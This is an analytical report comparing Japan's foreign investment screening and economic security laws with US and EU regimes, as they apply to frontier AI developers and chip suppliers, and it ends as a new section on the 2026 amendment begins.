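# Screening foreign investment in frontier AI developers and their chip suppliers: Japan's economic security laws compared with other regimes

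## How governments screen foreign investment, and what there is to screen in AI

Investment screening is a government's deal-by-deal review of foreign investments for risks to national security or public order. The government can allow an investment, attach conditions to it, block it or undo it. The OECD's *Investment and national security* describes screening as now the most common way to manage the security risks of foreign investment. The number of economies with a screening regime rose from 21 in 2016 to 52 in 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

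Suppose a foreign company wants to buy a fifth of a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) or of the company that makes its chips. Who can stop the purchase depends on where the target is.

In the United States, the president can block a foreign investment after a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a body of nine senior officials under the Treasury Secretary. The president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security and that no other law adequately addresses the danger, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In Japan, the finance minister and the minister responsible for the target's industry decide under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA). They can act on grounds of national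 security, public order, public safety or the smooth running of the economy, according to the Ministry of Finance's *外為法・投資審査制度 年次報告書* (2026). In the European Union, the member state where the target does business decides. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), the European Commission can issue an opinion, which the member state must consider but may reject.

American presidents had prohibited eleven deals by August 2026. Four of the targets were semiconductor companies and none was an AI developer.

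### Five questions to put to any regime

Screening laws differ a good deal in their details, but five questions bring out most of what a given law can do about a given deal:

1. Who counts as a foreign investor?
2. Which targets does the law cover?
3. Which transactions does it cover: a purchase of control, a minority stake, a purchase of assets, a loan?
4. When may the state act: only before the deal closes, or afterwards too?
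5. What may it order: conditions, prohibition, divestment (a forced sale)?

It can be hard to tell whether an investor is foreign. Japan classifies people by residence, so a Japanese citizen living abroad is a foreign investor and a foreign citizen living in Japan is not. Companies are harder to classify, because a foreign owner can buy through a local subsidiary. The EU's 2019 regulation covered only investments that came directly from outside the Union. The 2026 regulation also covers purchases by European companies under foreign control, and its screening extends to the "beneficial owner" behind a buyer who is merely a front. The United States may exempt investors with ties to Australia, Canada, New Zealand or the United Kingdom from some of its rules.

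Most countries use a list of sectors to decide which companies' investments to screen. In the Finance Ministry's comparison of the G7 countries, only Canada requires advance filings across all industries, and then only for large companies. The lists usually include chips. The new EU regulation requires every member state to screen investments in companies that produce or develop semiconductor technologies or that develop certain kinds of AI. It requires screening of investments in a cloud provider only where a member state has judged that provider critical.

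Screening laws cover more than full takeovers, because an investor can gain considerable influence with much less. The EU regulation covers investors who can materially affect a company's decisions without controlling it. Its examples of such influence include voting rights, board seats, contracts and a supplier's leverage over a customer. It excludes purely financial holdings, and it lets each member state decide whether to screen a foreign company that builds a new business instead of buying one. Japanese law also covers some loans of more than a year and the transfer of a business. The stake in a listed company that triggers a compulsory filing varies widely: 1% in Japan (with large exemptions), 10% in France and 25% in the United Kingdom.

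Timing matters because some damage is irreversible. An investor who has seen a company's technical secrets still knows them after a forced sale. The EU regulation gives essentially this reason for requiring clearance before closing in the sectors on its minimum list. But some deals escape notice and others don't have to be filed, so many states also have a call-in power, which lets them review a deal that nobody notified, sometimes after it has closed. In the United States, such a deal stays open to review indefinitely. EU states will have to be able to call in a deal for at least 15 months after it closes, and national law may extend that to five years, according to *FDI Screening in Ireland* (2026) by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox.

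Prohibition is the rarest outcome. CFIUS reviewed 347 filings in 2025. In 25 of them it adopted mitigation measures, which are conditions an investor accepts to reduce a security risk. In another seven, the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or because they refused its terms. By the end of the year it was monitoring 234 sets of conditions from past deals. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether such conditions work because governments almost always keep their content confidential, as the OECD noted in *The Relationship between FDI Screening and Merger Control Reviews* (2023). The public therefore knows much more about the few deals that governments block than about the larger number they allow with conditions.

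### What screening is meant to prevent

The economist Theodore Moran (2009), in *Foreign Acquisitions and National Security*, sorted the possible harms into three kinds, and official criteria in Japan and the EU cover much the same ground:

- Loss of technology. The buyer, or its government, acquires know-how that it could use against the target's home country.
- Interruption of supply. The home country comes to depend on a foreign-controlled supplier that might delay or refuse deliveries, or attach conditions to them.
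- Foreign leverage or spying. The owner uses its place inside the company to watch, sabotage or put pressure on the people who rely on it.

The categories overlap somewhat, since a supplier that can stop deliveries has leverage whether or not it ever stops them.

Moran's main contribution is a test for telling plausible fears from implausible ones. The reviewer must ask whether a product is vital, how many other suppliers exist in the world market, and what it would cost to switch to them. Steel is vital to the American military, but when the Russian firm Evraz bid for Oregon Steel, the four largest exporting countries accounted for no more than 40% of world trade in steel, so nobody could realistically have cut off the United States' supply.

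Nikon's 1989 bid for the lithography business of the American company Perkin Elmer came out differently. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Nikon already held about half of the world market for optical lithography machines, and Canon, also Japanese, held another fifth. Moran suggests using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from competition law, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. A market above 1,800 then counted as highly concentrated. Nikon and Canon alone give 50² + 20² = 2,900.

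Even a high score does not always justify blocking a deal. In 2000 the Dutch company ASML bid for Silicon Valley Group, a struggling American maker of lithography machines. Approving the sale would leave the United States dependent on a foreign near-monopolist, but blocking it would mean relying on a domestic supplier that might fail anyway. The chief executive of Intel, a major customer, urged CFIUS to approve the sale. Moran would allow such a purchase if it is the only way for the target to stay competitive.

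The same reasoning applies to loss of technology. In 1992 the French company Thomson-CSF, 58% owned by the French state, tried to buy the missile business of the American firm LTV. Most of LTV's know-how was available elsewhere, but one of its interceptors was at least a generation ahead of its rivals, and Thomson had previously sold weapons to Libya and Iraq. Moran considers the American objections legitimate, but calls it farfetched that China gained sensitive technology when Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business in 2005, because more than a dozen firms could already make such computers.

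Moran concedes that the test works less well for spying. If a foreign company buys the firm that protects a ministry's computer network, it could spy on the ministry for as long as the ministry keeps that firm, even if twenty others offer the same service. Moran would allow the sale and have the ministry change supplier, which works only if the ministry knows about the risk and is able to switch.

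Even a small foreign stake can raise security concerns. In 2007 the investment firm Bain Capital proposed to buy 3Com, an American maker of network equipment, with the Chinese company Huawei taking 16.5% and three of the eleven board seats. Moran finds it implausible that Huawei could have cut off supply from that position, and most of the technology was already on sale in China. The remaining fear was that Huawei would learn the weak points of equipment in American government networks. Analysts disagreed about that risk, and Bain withdrew before they had settled the question.

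Moran thinks interruption of supply is rare. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, when American companies asked the Commerce Department 91 times for help in speeding up military deliveries. Five of the requests concerned foreign suppliers, and congressional investigators found no sign that those suppliers had held back. But Japan's trade ministry once forced Kyocera's American subsidiary to withhold ceramic technology from the Tomahawk cruise missile programme. The Gulf War evidence also seems weak support for a general conclusion. The suppliers that the Commerce Department pursued through embassies were British and Japanese, and how friendly countries behaved in that war is a poor guide to what a rival would do in a confrontation with the United States.

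### Screening and its neighbours

Three other kinds of law can apply to the same companies, whether their owners or acquirers are domestic or foreign. Export control restricts the transfer of particular goods, software or know-how to foreign recipients. Merger control protects competition and consumers. Safety regulation governs how a developer builds, tests and releases its products.

Investment screening overlaps in places with export controls and merger review. The United States makes some CFIUS filings compulsory because the target's technology is subject to export controls. Merger and security reviewers can also both be concerned about dependence on a single supplier. The OECD's *National security considerations in competition enforcement* (2026) proposes that competition authorities can assess a security concern if it shows up as an economic effect, such as less choice of suppliers,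 but should leave it to other parts of government if it rests on intelligence or geopolitical judgment. Much of the concern about foreign owners of AI developers is of the second kind.

### The parts of an AI developer

A stake in an AI developer can matter for quite different reasons, depending on which part of the company the investor can reach:

- Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model. They are a computer file, though a very large one. Whoever has a copy and enough chips can run the model without any further help from the company that trained it, so a single leak can mean a complete loss of that model.
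- Training methods include the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the results of experiments, failed ones included. They let a rival build the next model as well as copy the current one.
- Staff carry much of this knowledge in their heads. They can also take it to a new employer without any shares changing hands.
- Compute contracts secure the chips, data centres and cloud services (together called compute) that a developer needs in order to train and run its models. Developers rent much of this capacity from other companies, some of which are also their investors. A supplier in that position may have more influence than its shareholding suggests.
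- User data includes conversations, uploaded documents and, where a model works inside a customer's systems, whatever it has permission to open there. Here the concern is mostly spying.

A shareholder does not automatically get any of these. Someone who owns 5% and reads the annual accounts learns little about training methods, while an investor with a smaller stake may learn a lot through a board seat and a right to technical briefings. A condition such as "no access to technical information" can therefore make sense as an alternative to a ban, although it may be harder to enforce at an AI developer than at a factory.

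### The compute chain

AI chips come from a long chain of companies, most of which do no AI research. A designer such as Nvidia typically owns no chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. The largest foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. Foundries depend on equipment makers, including ASML for lithography and Tokyo Electron for several other steps. They also depend on suppliers of materials such as silicon wafers and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. Finished processors go into servers together with memory chips, and the servers go into data centres, which also need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Cloud companies then rent out the computing power. Some firms do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and trains frontier models.

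The likely harm from a foreign investment depends on the company's place in the AI supply chain. For a chip designer, the main risk is loss of technology. For a foundry or an equipment maker, interruption of supply matters at least as much, because a customer may have few alternatives and may need years to qualify a new supplier. A data centre operator could also interrupt service, and it creates a risk of spying because it physically controls the machines that hold a developer's weights and its users' data.

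Japan mainly supplies equipment and materials to this chain. In 2023 it added semiconductors and cloud software to the most sensitive sectors it screens, and in 2024 it added the machines, parts and materials used only to make chips.

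## Japan's screening of foreign investors under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Japan's parliament passed FEFTA in 1949, when the country was short of foreign currency, and the law prohibited most dealings with other countries. Since 1979 foreigners have in principle been free to invest after notifying the government, and since 1991 most have only had to report afterwards. The present system dates largely from 2019, when parliament tightened the rules for sensitive industries and exempted many passive investors from filing, according to the Finance Ministry's annual report.

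Parliament amended the law again in May 2026 to give ministers more power over high-risk investors. The government also wants to raise the stock of foreign direct investment to ¥120 trillion by 2030, and it plans to exempt many software companies from screening. For AI developers, this exemption may matter more than the new powers.

### From filing to forced sale

A foreign investor has to file before investing in a Japanese company that does business in a designated sector. The law counts non-residents and foreign companies as foreign investors, as well as any company established in Japan in which they hold at least half the votes, directly or indirectly. A partnership also counts if they contribute at least half its capital or make up most of its managing partners. Many filings therefore come from local subsidiaries. In fiscal 2025 (April 2025 to March 2026), investors classed as Japanese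 made 615 of the 1,872 filings for share purchases, and 227 of those 615 came from investors whose ultimate parent was American.

The Finance Ministry and the ministries responsible for each industry set the designated sectors by public notice, so they can change the list without going back to parliament. In July 2025, 1,898 of Japan's 4,041 listed companies, about 47%, were in a designated sector, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research, a Japanese think tank, in *外為法の投資審査制度の見直しの動向* (2026). Exemptions are mostly unavailable in the core sectors, a more sensitive subset that includes weapons, nuclear power, chip-making equipment and parts of the electricity and telecommunications industries.

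The 1% threshold for listed companies applies to shares or votes, including those held by closely related parties. It is this low because Japanese company law lets a holder of 1% of the votes put items on the agenda of a shareholders' meeting. For an unlisted company, a single share is enough.

After investing, a foreign investor with 1% or more of a listed company in a designated sector must file separately before voting to put itself or a related person on the board. It must also file before voting for its own proposal to sell or close a designated business.

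Once the government accepts a filing, the investor has to wait 30 days. The ministers can shorten the wait if they see no problem, and they usually do. According to the annual report, they can also extend it to four months. Some accounts of the law put the limit at five months. The extra month appears to be for cases in which the government's advisory council says it cannot give its opinion within four.

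During the wait, officials look at three things:

- The target: whether the deal could leak sensitive technology or information, weaken an industry that matters to national security, or disrupt the supply of goods and services that the country needs.
- The investor: who really controls it, how it has behaved in the past, and which foreign laws and treaties bind it.
- The deal: how large the holding is, and whether the investor is likely to seek a board seat, push for the sale of a business or ask for secret technical information.

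If the ministers conclude that an investment would do serious harm, they must consult an advisory body, the Council on Customs, Tariff, Foreign Exchange and Other Transactions. They can then recommend that the investor change or abandon the deal, and order it to do so if it refuses. If the investor breaks an order, or a recommendation it has accepted, the ministers can order it to sell its shares. They can also order a sale if an investor failed to file, filed false information or bought before the waiting period ended, but only if they find that the investment itself is harmful. Investing without a required filing is also a crime. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of ¥1 million or three times the value of the investment, whichever is higher.

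By August 2026, the Japanese government had formally moved to stop only two deals, one involving an electricity company in 2008 and one involving a machine tool maker in April 2026. It has not ordered an investor to sell shares since it gained that power in 2017.

### Exemptions, and the investors who cannot use them

Investors who only want a financial return can often skip the filing. They have to keep three promises for as long as they hold the shares:

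1. Neither they nor people related to them will join the board.
2. They will not propose that the company sell or close a business in a designated sector.
3. They will not seek access to non-public technical information about that business.

Foreign investors then report the purchase within 45 days. If they break a promise, the ministers can order them to comply and can eventually force them to sell if the investment is harmful.

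How much the exemption covers depends on the company and the investor. In designated sectors outside the core, an ordinary investor that keeps the three basic promises can buy any number of shares. In a listed core company, it can buy up to 10%, and it must also stay out of board and committee discussions of the core business and not send the board written proposals that demand a response by a deadline. Foreign banks and other regulated financial institutions can buy more than 10% of a listed core company by keeping only the three basic promises. No foreign investor can use the exemption for an unlisted core company, which matters for AI because most start-ups are unlisted.

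Foreign governments, companies they control and people who have recently broken the law cannot use the exemption either, although the ministry can certify individual sovereign wealth funds as safe. In May 2025 the government added "specified foreign investors", meaning investors whom a foreign law, or a contract with a foreign government, obliges to help that government gather information. The group also includes organisations that such investors control, for instance through half of the votes or a third of the board seats. All of them must now file for every designated sector.

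The 2025 rule was meant to close a gap in the exemption. Private companies that had to give their governments information on request could buy shares without prior review, even though they could pose much the same risk as state-owned companies.

The rule also covers investors whose obligation is less direct, such as a company incorporated in one country but with its real headquarters in another, where the law requires cooperation with intelligence gathering. Such an investor loses the exemption only for core companies that the government has also designated as critical infrastructure operators. It can still buy up to 10% of any other listed core company under the exemption if it also promises not to access any non-public information about the core business, place staff in the company or recruit from it.

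This definition of a risky investor is sensible because it depends on legal duties that an official can look up. It is less useful against informal pressure, since a foreign government may have considerable influence over a fund that has signed no agreement and whose home country has no such law.

### The caseload

Foreign investors made 3,401 prior notifications in fiscal 2025, up from 2,903 the year before and 594 in fiscal 2018. The number more than tripled in fiscal 2019, after the government added software, information processing, chip manufacturing and some telecommunications businesses to the designated sectors. The ministry calls these businesses "cybersecurity-related", a label that covers much of the ordinary IT industry.

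That group still dominates the caseload. The ministry puts its share at 55% of filings in fiscal 2025, although the detailed table in the same annual report gives 2,443 out of 4,214 sector entries, or 58%. (One filing can count under several sectors.)

Of the 3,401 filings, 1,872 were for share purchases, including 1,623 in unlisted companies. Another 1,316 were about decisions by existing shareholders, mostly votes on directors. Many of these are routine. In fiscal 2024, 658 of the 1,034 filings on board appointments were for reappointments, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance. The ministry plans to stop requiring most filings for reappointments, which would have reduced that year's total by up to 23%.

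Reviews took an average of 9.2 working days in fiscal 2025. Officials finished about a quarter of cases within five working days and about two-thirds within two weeks.

These averages leave out the 484 filings that investors withdrew, roughly one for every seven that were not withdrawn. Some investors had given up the investment, while others corrected their papers and filed again. The ministry does not separate the two groups, so the number of abandoned deals is unknown. The Daiwa Institute thinks withdrawals help to explain why formal recommendations are so rare. An investor who expects a refusal after talking with officials has good reason to withdraw before it becomes formal. If that is right, the two formal interventions understate how often Japan stops a deal, and the average of 9.2 days probably leaves out many of the hardest cases.

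In fiscal 2025 the ministry discovered that investors had failed to submit 580 required filings and reports, down from 1,184 two years earlier. It blames most of these failures on ignorance of the rules or weak internal controls, and says that missed filings on board appointments are especially common. Since 2022, staff in its regional offices have looked for unreported investments, partly because many small companies outside the big cities hold sensitive technology.

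The annual report also compares Japan with the rest of the G7:

| Country | Share of a listed company that triggers a compulsory filing | Filings in a year | Power over deals outside compulsory filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1% | 3,401 | Only if an exempt investor breaks its promises |
| United Kingdom | 25% | 1,135 | Yes |
| Italy | 3% or 10%, by sector | 660 | No |
| France | 10% | 392 | No |
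| Germany | 10% or 20%, by sector | 339 | Yes, from 25% |
| United States | 25% for some state-backed investors; no minimum for some critical technologies | 325, including voluntary filings | Yes |
| Canada | 33%, large companies only | 10 | Yes |

The figures cover slightly different years and types of filing. Canada's ten filings are full applications on economic grounds, and another 1,128 investors sent a simpler notice. Japan's total includes filings for votes on directors, but its 1,872 filings for share purchases alone are well above the British total.

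The last column shows a weakness in Japan's system as of mid-2026. Japan required advance filings for a wider range of deals than any other G7 country but, unlike the United States or Britain, had almost no power over deals outside that requirement. If a company was outside the designated sectors, the government could require a report from a foreign investor who bought 10% or more, but it could not intervene in the purchase.

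### The 2026 amendment

Parliament passed the amendment on 29 May 2026, and the government promulgated it on 5 June. The only provision that took effect immediately requires the ministers to consult other parts of government when national security requires it. The rest must come into force within a year of promulgation, and the Daiwa Institute expects this around spring 2027. Many details depend on Cabinet Orders that Ministry of Finance officials said in August were still to come. The thresholds below come from the ministry's published plans and could change.

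#### Indirect acquisitions

If a fund from a third country buys an American company that owns a Japanese maker of chip-making parts, the fund gains control of the Japanese firm. Nobody has bought Japanese shares, so nobody has to file in Japan under the rules that apply until the amendment takes effect. Under the amendment, the fund will have to file if it takes at least half of the American company's votes or fills most of its board.

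The test is much stricter for high-risk investors, by which the ministry means those who cannot use the exemption. They will have to file if the company they are buying holds at least 1% of a listed Japanese company in a designated sector, or any shares in an unlisted one. Other buyers will have to file only if the company they are buying holds at least 50% of the Japanese company.

Enforcement could be difficult because both the buyer and the company it buys may be abroad. If an order against the buyer would not work, the ministers will be able to order the company that directly owns the Japanese shares to sell them.

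#### Nominees

The amendment also deals with Japanese residents and companies that invest on someone else's behalf. The present law covers those who invest with a foreigner's money and at the foreigner's risk. The new rules extend to anyone who invests on instructions under a contract or a foreign law, and to relatives, employees and others with a special tie to the person they are acting for. These newly covered investors will have to file only if the person they are acting for is a high-risk investor. The clearest case is a Japanese employee who buys shares because a foreign state-owned company told them to. This may also be one of the hardest cases to detect, because the share register would not show the instruction.

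#### A five-year call-in power

For the first time, the government will be able to intervene after an investment in a company outside the designated sectors. It can demand a report, then recommend or order mitigation measures or a sale of the shares. In an emergency, it can issue an order immediately.

The power applies only to high-risk investors, only to stakes of 10% or more, and only for five years after the investment. There must also be a reason to think the investment has become dangerous, such as a change in the international situation. The ministry gives the example of the Covid pandemic, when masks and medical gowns suddenly became important to national security. The ministry argues that designating every business that might one day matter to national security would overwhelm reviewers and deter investors.

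The five-year limit protects investors from permanent uncertainty. The power could still be useful in AI, where a start-up that looks harmless can become important within five years.

#### Conditions that bind

Japan already cleared some deals subject to conditions that investors wrote into their filings. The amendment makes these conditions, known as mitigation measures, a formal part of the system. An investor who wants to change or drop a condition will have to file again and wait for a new review. The ministers will also have clear authority to order mitigation measures, and they can force a sale if an investor ignores its commitments.

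The ministry plans a guideline with examples of conditions for three kinds of risk. An investor with links to a foreign government would state that the government will not influence its votes. An investor buying into an important supplier would promise not to propose closing or shrinking the business. Where the concern is technology, the investor would promise not to obtain confidential information or suggest disclosing it to others. Officials would monitor investors through questionnaires and interviews. The ministry accepts that some risks are too great for any condition to address.

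Clearer rules on conditional approval could allow deals that the government would otherwise have stopped. The Daiwa Institute is unsure how many, since officials were already negotiating conditions without an explicit legal basis. The annual report does not give the number of deals cleared with conditions, so any change will be difficult to detect.

#### The Japan Foreign Investment Committee

The government set up the Japan Foreign Investment Committee (JFIC) on 29 June 2026. The Finance Ministry and the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the cabinet, chair it jointly. The other main members are the foreign, trade and defence ministries, joined by the ministry responsible for the target company's industry. Senior officials normally represent the ministries, division heads do the routine work, and cabinet ministers attend when necessary.

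At the launch, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that ministries needed better reviewing skills and must not work in isolation, according to the Prime Minister's Office. JFIC is supposed to pool what the ministries know about particular investors, including information from the intelligence services. It should also help them see where a company fits into the supply chain for defence equipment or other vital goods, which a ministry that knows only its own industry might miss.

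JFIC, often called the Japanese CFIUS, has no power of its own to block a deal. The finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry still decide. They must ask other agencies for their opinions where security makes it necessary, but the law does not require them to follow the advice. JFIC also depends on the rest of the system to bring it cases, so it will rarely hear about a small investment that nobody had to report. It chooses which deals to discuss based on the target's business and technology, the investor's background and the size of the stake.

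The public will learn only a little more than before. The ministry says it will announce orders, but it will not normally announce a recommendation before the investor does, because the news could move share prices. In June 2026 it also proposed letting the advisory council keep secret that it has met to discuss a particular deal.

### Where AI companies fit

The ministry's summary of the designated sectors has 34 entries, from weapons to leather goods, and none is for artificial intelligence. The law covers a company that develops AI models only if it also counts as a software company, an information processing company or a provider of cloud programs.

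Most frontier AI developers are probably in a designated sector today, because the software category is so broad. It is less clear whether they are in a core sector. The core list includes cybersecurity services, programs designed specially for critical infrastructure, and cloud programs. These categories depend on what a program is for and who uses it, not on how capable a model is, so a small company that writes control software for power grids could be core while a company with a much more capable general-purpose model might not be.

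This is the part of the list that the government now intends to shorten. In January 2026 the advisory council recommended limiting the IT designations to businesses that cybersecurity and similar concerns really require. In June Japan's Ministry of Finance explained how it would do this for software and related businesses. Core businesses would stay on the list. Outside the core, it would keep only certain kinds of business, including:

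- software connected with the infrastructure and goods that the Economic Security Promotion Act covers;
- software for handling large amounts of personal information, or technical information that companies protect as trade secrets.

The change would remove other software businesses, ropeways and pet-keeping businesses from the list. The ministry can make it by notice, and the exact wording of that notice will determine which AI developers remain on the list.

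The Daiwa Institute expects the change to encourage foreign investment in Japanese AI start-ups. That seems likely for many of them, but the second item on the list could still cover a good number. A company whose assistant reads customers' contracts, designs and source code seems to fit that item fairly well. A company that trains a model and licenses it to customers to run on their own machines may not fit at all, since it might never handle their data.

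The test for staying on the list therefore mostly concerns user data. This is a reasonable response to the risk of spying, but it does much less to address the loss of model weights or training methods, which would worry a government just as much if the developer had no users.

A second planned change could in theory fill that gap. Japan's Ministry of Finance wants to designate companies by the technology they hold as well as by their line of business, because a company's industry is often a poor guide to whether it has sensitive technology. Any company with a listed technology would count as core. For now, ministry officials intend to use two existing lists for controlling technology transfers abroad, partly because investors can check a list fairly easily.

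One of the two lists appears to be the list of technologies that Japanese companies must report to the government before certain transfers abroad. The examples given by CISTEC (2025), a Japanese centre for information on security export controls, are all manufacturing technologies, including methods for making ceramic capacitors, radio filters, copper foil and materials for carbon fibre. The government later added battery technologies, and planned to add displays and endoscopes in January 2026. An AI developer would probably be covered this way only if it held some other controlled technology, or if Japan added model weights or training methods to one of the lists.

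Chip suppliers, by contrast, would still face screening under the June plan. The IT group that the advisory council wanted to narrow includes chip manufacturing, but the plan's cuts are to software and related businesses. The core sectors stay, including the chip-related ones that Japan added in 2023 and 2024. The technology lists could bring in more suppliers, though the ministry expects few extra filings because most of the companies concerned are already in designated sectors.

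Japan will probably keep screening almost any foreign purchase of shares in companies that help make AI chips, except small passive stakes in listed companies. It may stop screening some purchases of shares in companies that use those chips to train models.

### A 5% stake in a Tokyo developer

Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy 5% of an unlisted company in Tokyo that trains general-purpose AI models and does no other sensitive business.

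Under the rules in force in late 2026, the company is probably in a designated sector because it is a software business, but not in a core sector. An ordinary private fund that makes the three promises can invest at once and report within 45 days. If it wants a board seat or technical briefings, it has to file and wait, most likely for about two weeks. Officials could approve the deal on condition that the fund does not access confidential information. A state-owned fund must file even if it plans to be completely passive.

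If an unlisted company is in a core sector, perhaps because its software counts as a cloud program, every foreign fund that invests in it must file. No exemption applies, whatever the size of the stake.

After the planned change, the answer depends on whether the company stays on the list:

| The developer's status | Ordinary private fund buying 5% | State-owned or other high-risk fund buying 5% |
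|---|---|---|
| Core | Must file and wait | Must file and wait |
| Designated but not core | No filing if it makes the three promises | Must file and wait |
| No longer designated | No filing and no report | No filing and no report |

If the company stays on the list because its product handles customers' trade secrets, little changes for an ordinary fund, though any conditions will bind it more firmly. If the fund has to file, it will also have to disclose more at the start. The ministry plans to ask funds who manages them, how they make decisions and who their main investors are, which officials now usually ask during the review. The new rules on indirect acquisitions would also apply. If a high-risk investor later took control of the fund by buying its management company, that investor would probably have to file in Japan over the fund's 5% stake. An ordinary buyer would not, because the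 stake is far below 50%.

If the company were no longer on the list, the fund would not have to file or make the three promises, which are conditions of an exemption it would no longer need. Japan's investment law would not prevent the fund, even if it were state-owned, from taking a board seat and asking to see training results. Neither the new call-in power nor the duty to report the purchase afterwards would apply, because both start at 10%.

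Other laws might still apply, including export controls on particular technologies, and the company could refuse to share its secrets. But a high-risk investor with a 5% stake, a board seat and regular technical briefings would be outside the screening system, even though one with a passive 12% stake could be called in for review for five years. The ministry could close much of this gap by keeping developers of the most capable models on the list when it writes the notice, or by lowering the 10% minimum for high-risk investors in those developers.

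## Japan's oversight of infrastructure operators and critical goods under the Economic Security Promotion Act

The Economic Security Promotion Act, which parliament passed in 2022, applies to Japanese companies whoever owns them, while FEFTA applies when a foreign investor buys into one. The Act has four parts. The two that matter most for AI are support for the supply of critical goods and a review of the equipment that infrastructure companies use. The other two are funding for sensitive research and secrecy for certain patent applications.

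Neither the infrastructure review nor the critical goods rules let the government veto a share purchase. In the infrastructure review, officials look at an operator's suppliers, including who owns them, and can tell the operator to use a different one. This deals with foreign ownership only indirectly, but it also reaches suppliers abroad, whose shareholders Japan mostly has no power to screen.

### The infrastructure review

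If a power company buys a control system from a supplier that a foreign government can influence, the supplier could hide a malicious program in it, tell an attacker about its weak points, or stop maintaining it. The government's draft guidelines for the review, which it published in July 2026 and planned to adopt that autumn, give all three as examples of what the law should prevent.

The law originally listed 14 covered sectors: electricity, gas, oil, water, railways, trucking, ocean shipping, aviation, airports, telecommunications, broadcasting, post, finance and credit cards. Parliament added port transport in 2024, after a cyberattack on the port of Nagoya, and medical care in 2026.

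The minister responsible for each sector sets criteria and designates individual companies. The criteria depend on a company's size and on how easily others could replace its service. A credit card issuer meets them if it has at least 10 million card contracts and extends at least ¥4 trillion of credit a year, according to the trade ministry's guide for card companies. Companies that meet the criteria are not automatically designated, and under the guidelines ministers should be cautious about designating small and medium-sized companies.

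The government had designated 257 operators by 31 July 2025, according to its expert panel on economic security law in *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言* (2026). By 1 July 2026 there were 258, according to a newsletter from the Japanese law firm Miyake (2026). Operators filed 972 plans, nearly four each, between 17 May 2024, when the review started, and the end of March 2025.

An operator must file a plan before it installs critical equipment or outsources important maintenance or operation of it. Critical equipment can be a machine or a program, and the ministries define it separately for each sector. For grid operators, it means the systems that balance supply and demand across the whole service area and those that monitor and control power lines and substations, according to the trade ministry's guide for electricity companies (2024).

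The plan describes the equipment, what it does and where it will be. It also has to cover the supplier in some detail. The guidelines and a Cabinet Office leaflet for suppliers (2024) list the main items:

- the supplier's name, address and country of incorporation;
- anyone who directly holds 5% or more of its votes, and their nationality;
- its directors and other officers, and their nationalities;
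- any foreign government that accounts for a large share of its sales;
- where it makes the equipment;
- what has been done to reduce the risk.

Operators must also report on the suppliers of important components and on maintenance contractors. If a contractor subcontracts the work, the filing should in principle name the subcontractors at every tier. A supplier that does not want its customer to see sensitive information can send it directly to the ministry.

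The operator then waits 30 days. The minister can shorten the wait or extend it by up to three months, according to government slides for the expert panel in July 2026. Reviewers consider whether someone outside Japan has a strong influence over the supplier, whether its products have had security flaws, and whether it has broken Japanese law. They also consider any reports linking the supplier to sabotage against Japan or its allies. The government does not publish detailed criteria, because publishing them would help the people it is trying to stop.

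The operator's own steps to reduce the risk also count. It might check who can enter the supplier's production site, keep logs of maintenance work, store isolated backups, or plan for the supplier withdrawing support. These steps resemble the mitigation measures that investors accept under FEFTA, but the customer carries them out. That may make them more reliable, since a power company has its own reasons to want its control system to work.

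The Cabinet Office's 2024 briefing on the system explains that if the minister finds a high risk of sabotage, the minister can recommend or order that the operator take protective steps before going ahead. Those steps can include replacing the equipment or changing the supplier. The minister can also intervene after the equipment is in use. Recommendations and orders apply only to the operator, though a foreign supplier may lose a customer as a result.

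Operators of large systems have often bought and set up equipment before they file for review, because the law treats equipment as introduced only when it goes into service. Rejecting a supplier at that point could mean cancelled contracts and a delayed service, which probably makes reviewers reluctant to do it. The draft guidelines therefore urge operators to consult the ministry while they are still choosing suppliers.

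### What supplier review leaves out

The law defines the harm narrowly, as attempts from outside Japan to disrupt an infrastructure service through the supply or maintenance of its equipment. In Moran's terms, that is interruption of supply and sabotage. The definition excludes theft of a supplier's technology, and probably also spying that leaves the service running, although the guidelines do count the deletion or alteration of data that the service needs as harm.

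The guidelines also exclude attacks by outsiders who have no connection with supplying or maintaining the equipment. If a hacker breaks into a bank, cybersecurity law applies, even if the review should have caught a weakness in the bank's equipment.

### Support for critical goods

The critical goods scheme relies mainly on subsidies. The government can designate a good if people's survival, daily life or the economy depends on it, Japan relies or might come to rely too heavily on outside sources, and there is a real danger that someone abroad will cut off supply. By December 2025 it had designated 16 goods, including semiconductors, cloud programs, machine tools, batteries, critical minerals, drones and satellites.

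A company that wants support submits a plan, for instance to build a factory, hold a stockpile or develop a substitute. If the minister approves the plan, the company can receive subsidies or cheaper loans, and it must report its progress every year. According to the expert panel, by 24 December 2025 the government had set aside about ¥2.55 trillion and approved 135 plans, with up to ¥1.44 trillion in aid.

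For some goods, the company must also take steps to prevent technology leaks. The government added this condition because losing a core technology today could make Japan dependent on foreign suppliers later. It applies to semiconductors, machine tools and industrial robots, aircraft parts, batteries and advanced electronic components. The panel's list does not include cloud programs, so companies that receive support for them do not appear to have the same duty under this scheme.

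These conditions apply only to companies that want the support. But if private companies cannot secure the supply of a designated good, the government can intervene. Under Article 44 of the Act, as published in English by the Justice Ministry's Japanese Law Translation service, the minister can stockpile such goods. In an emergency, the minister can sell some of them below the market price. Since 2025, the government has also been able to acquire a factory and pay a private company to run it.

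### The 2026 amendment

Parliament amended the Act in June 2026. The amendment, promulgated on 17 June as Act No. 38, takes effect in stages.

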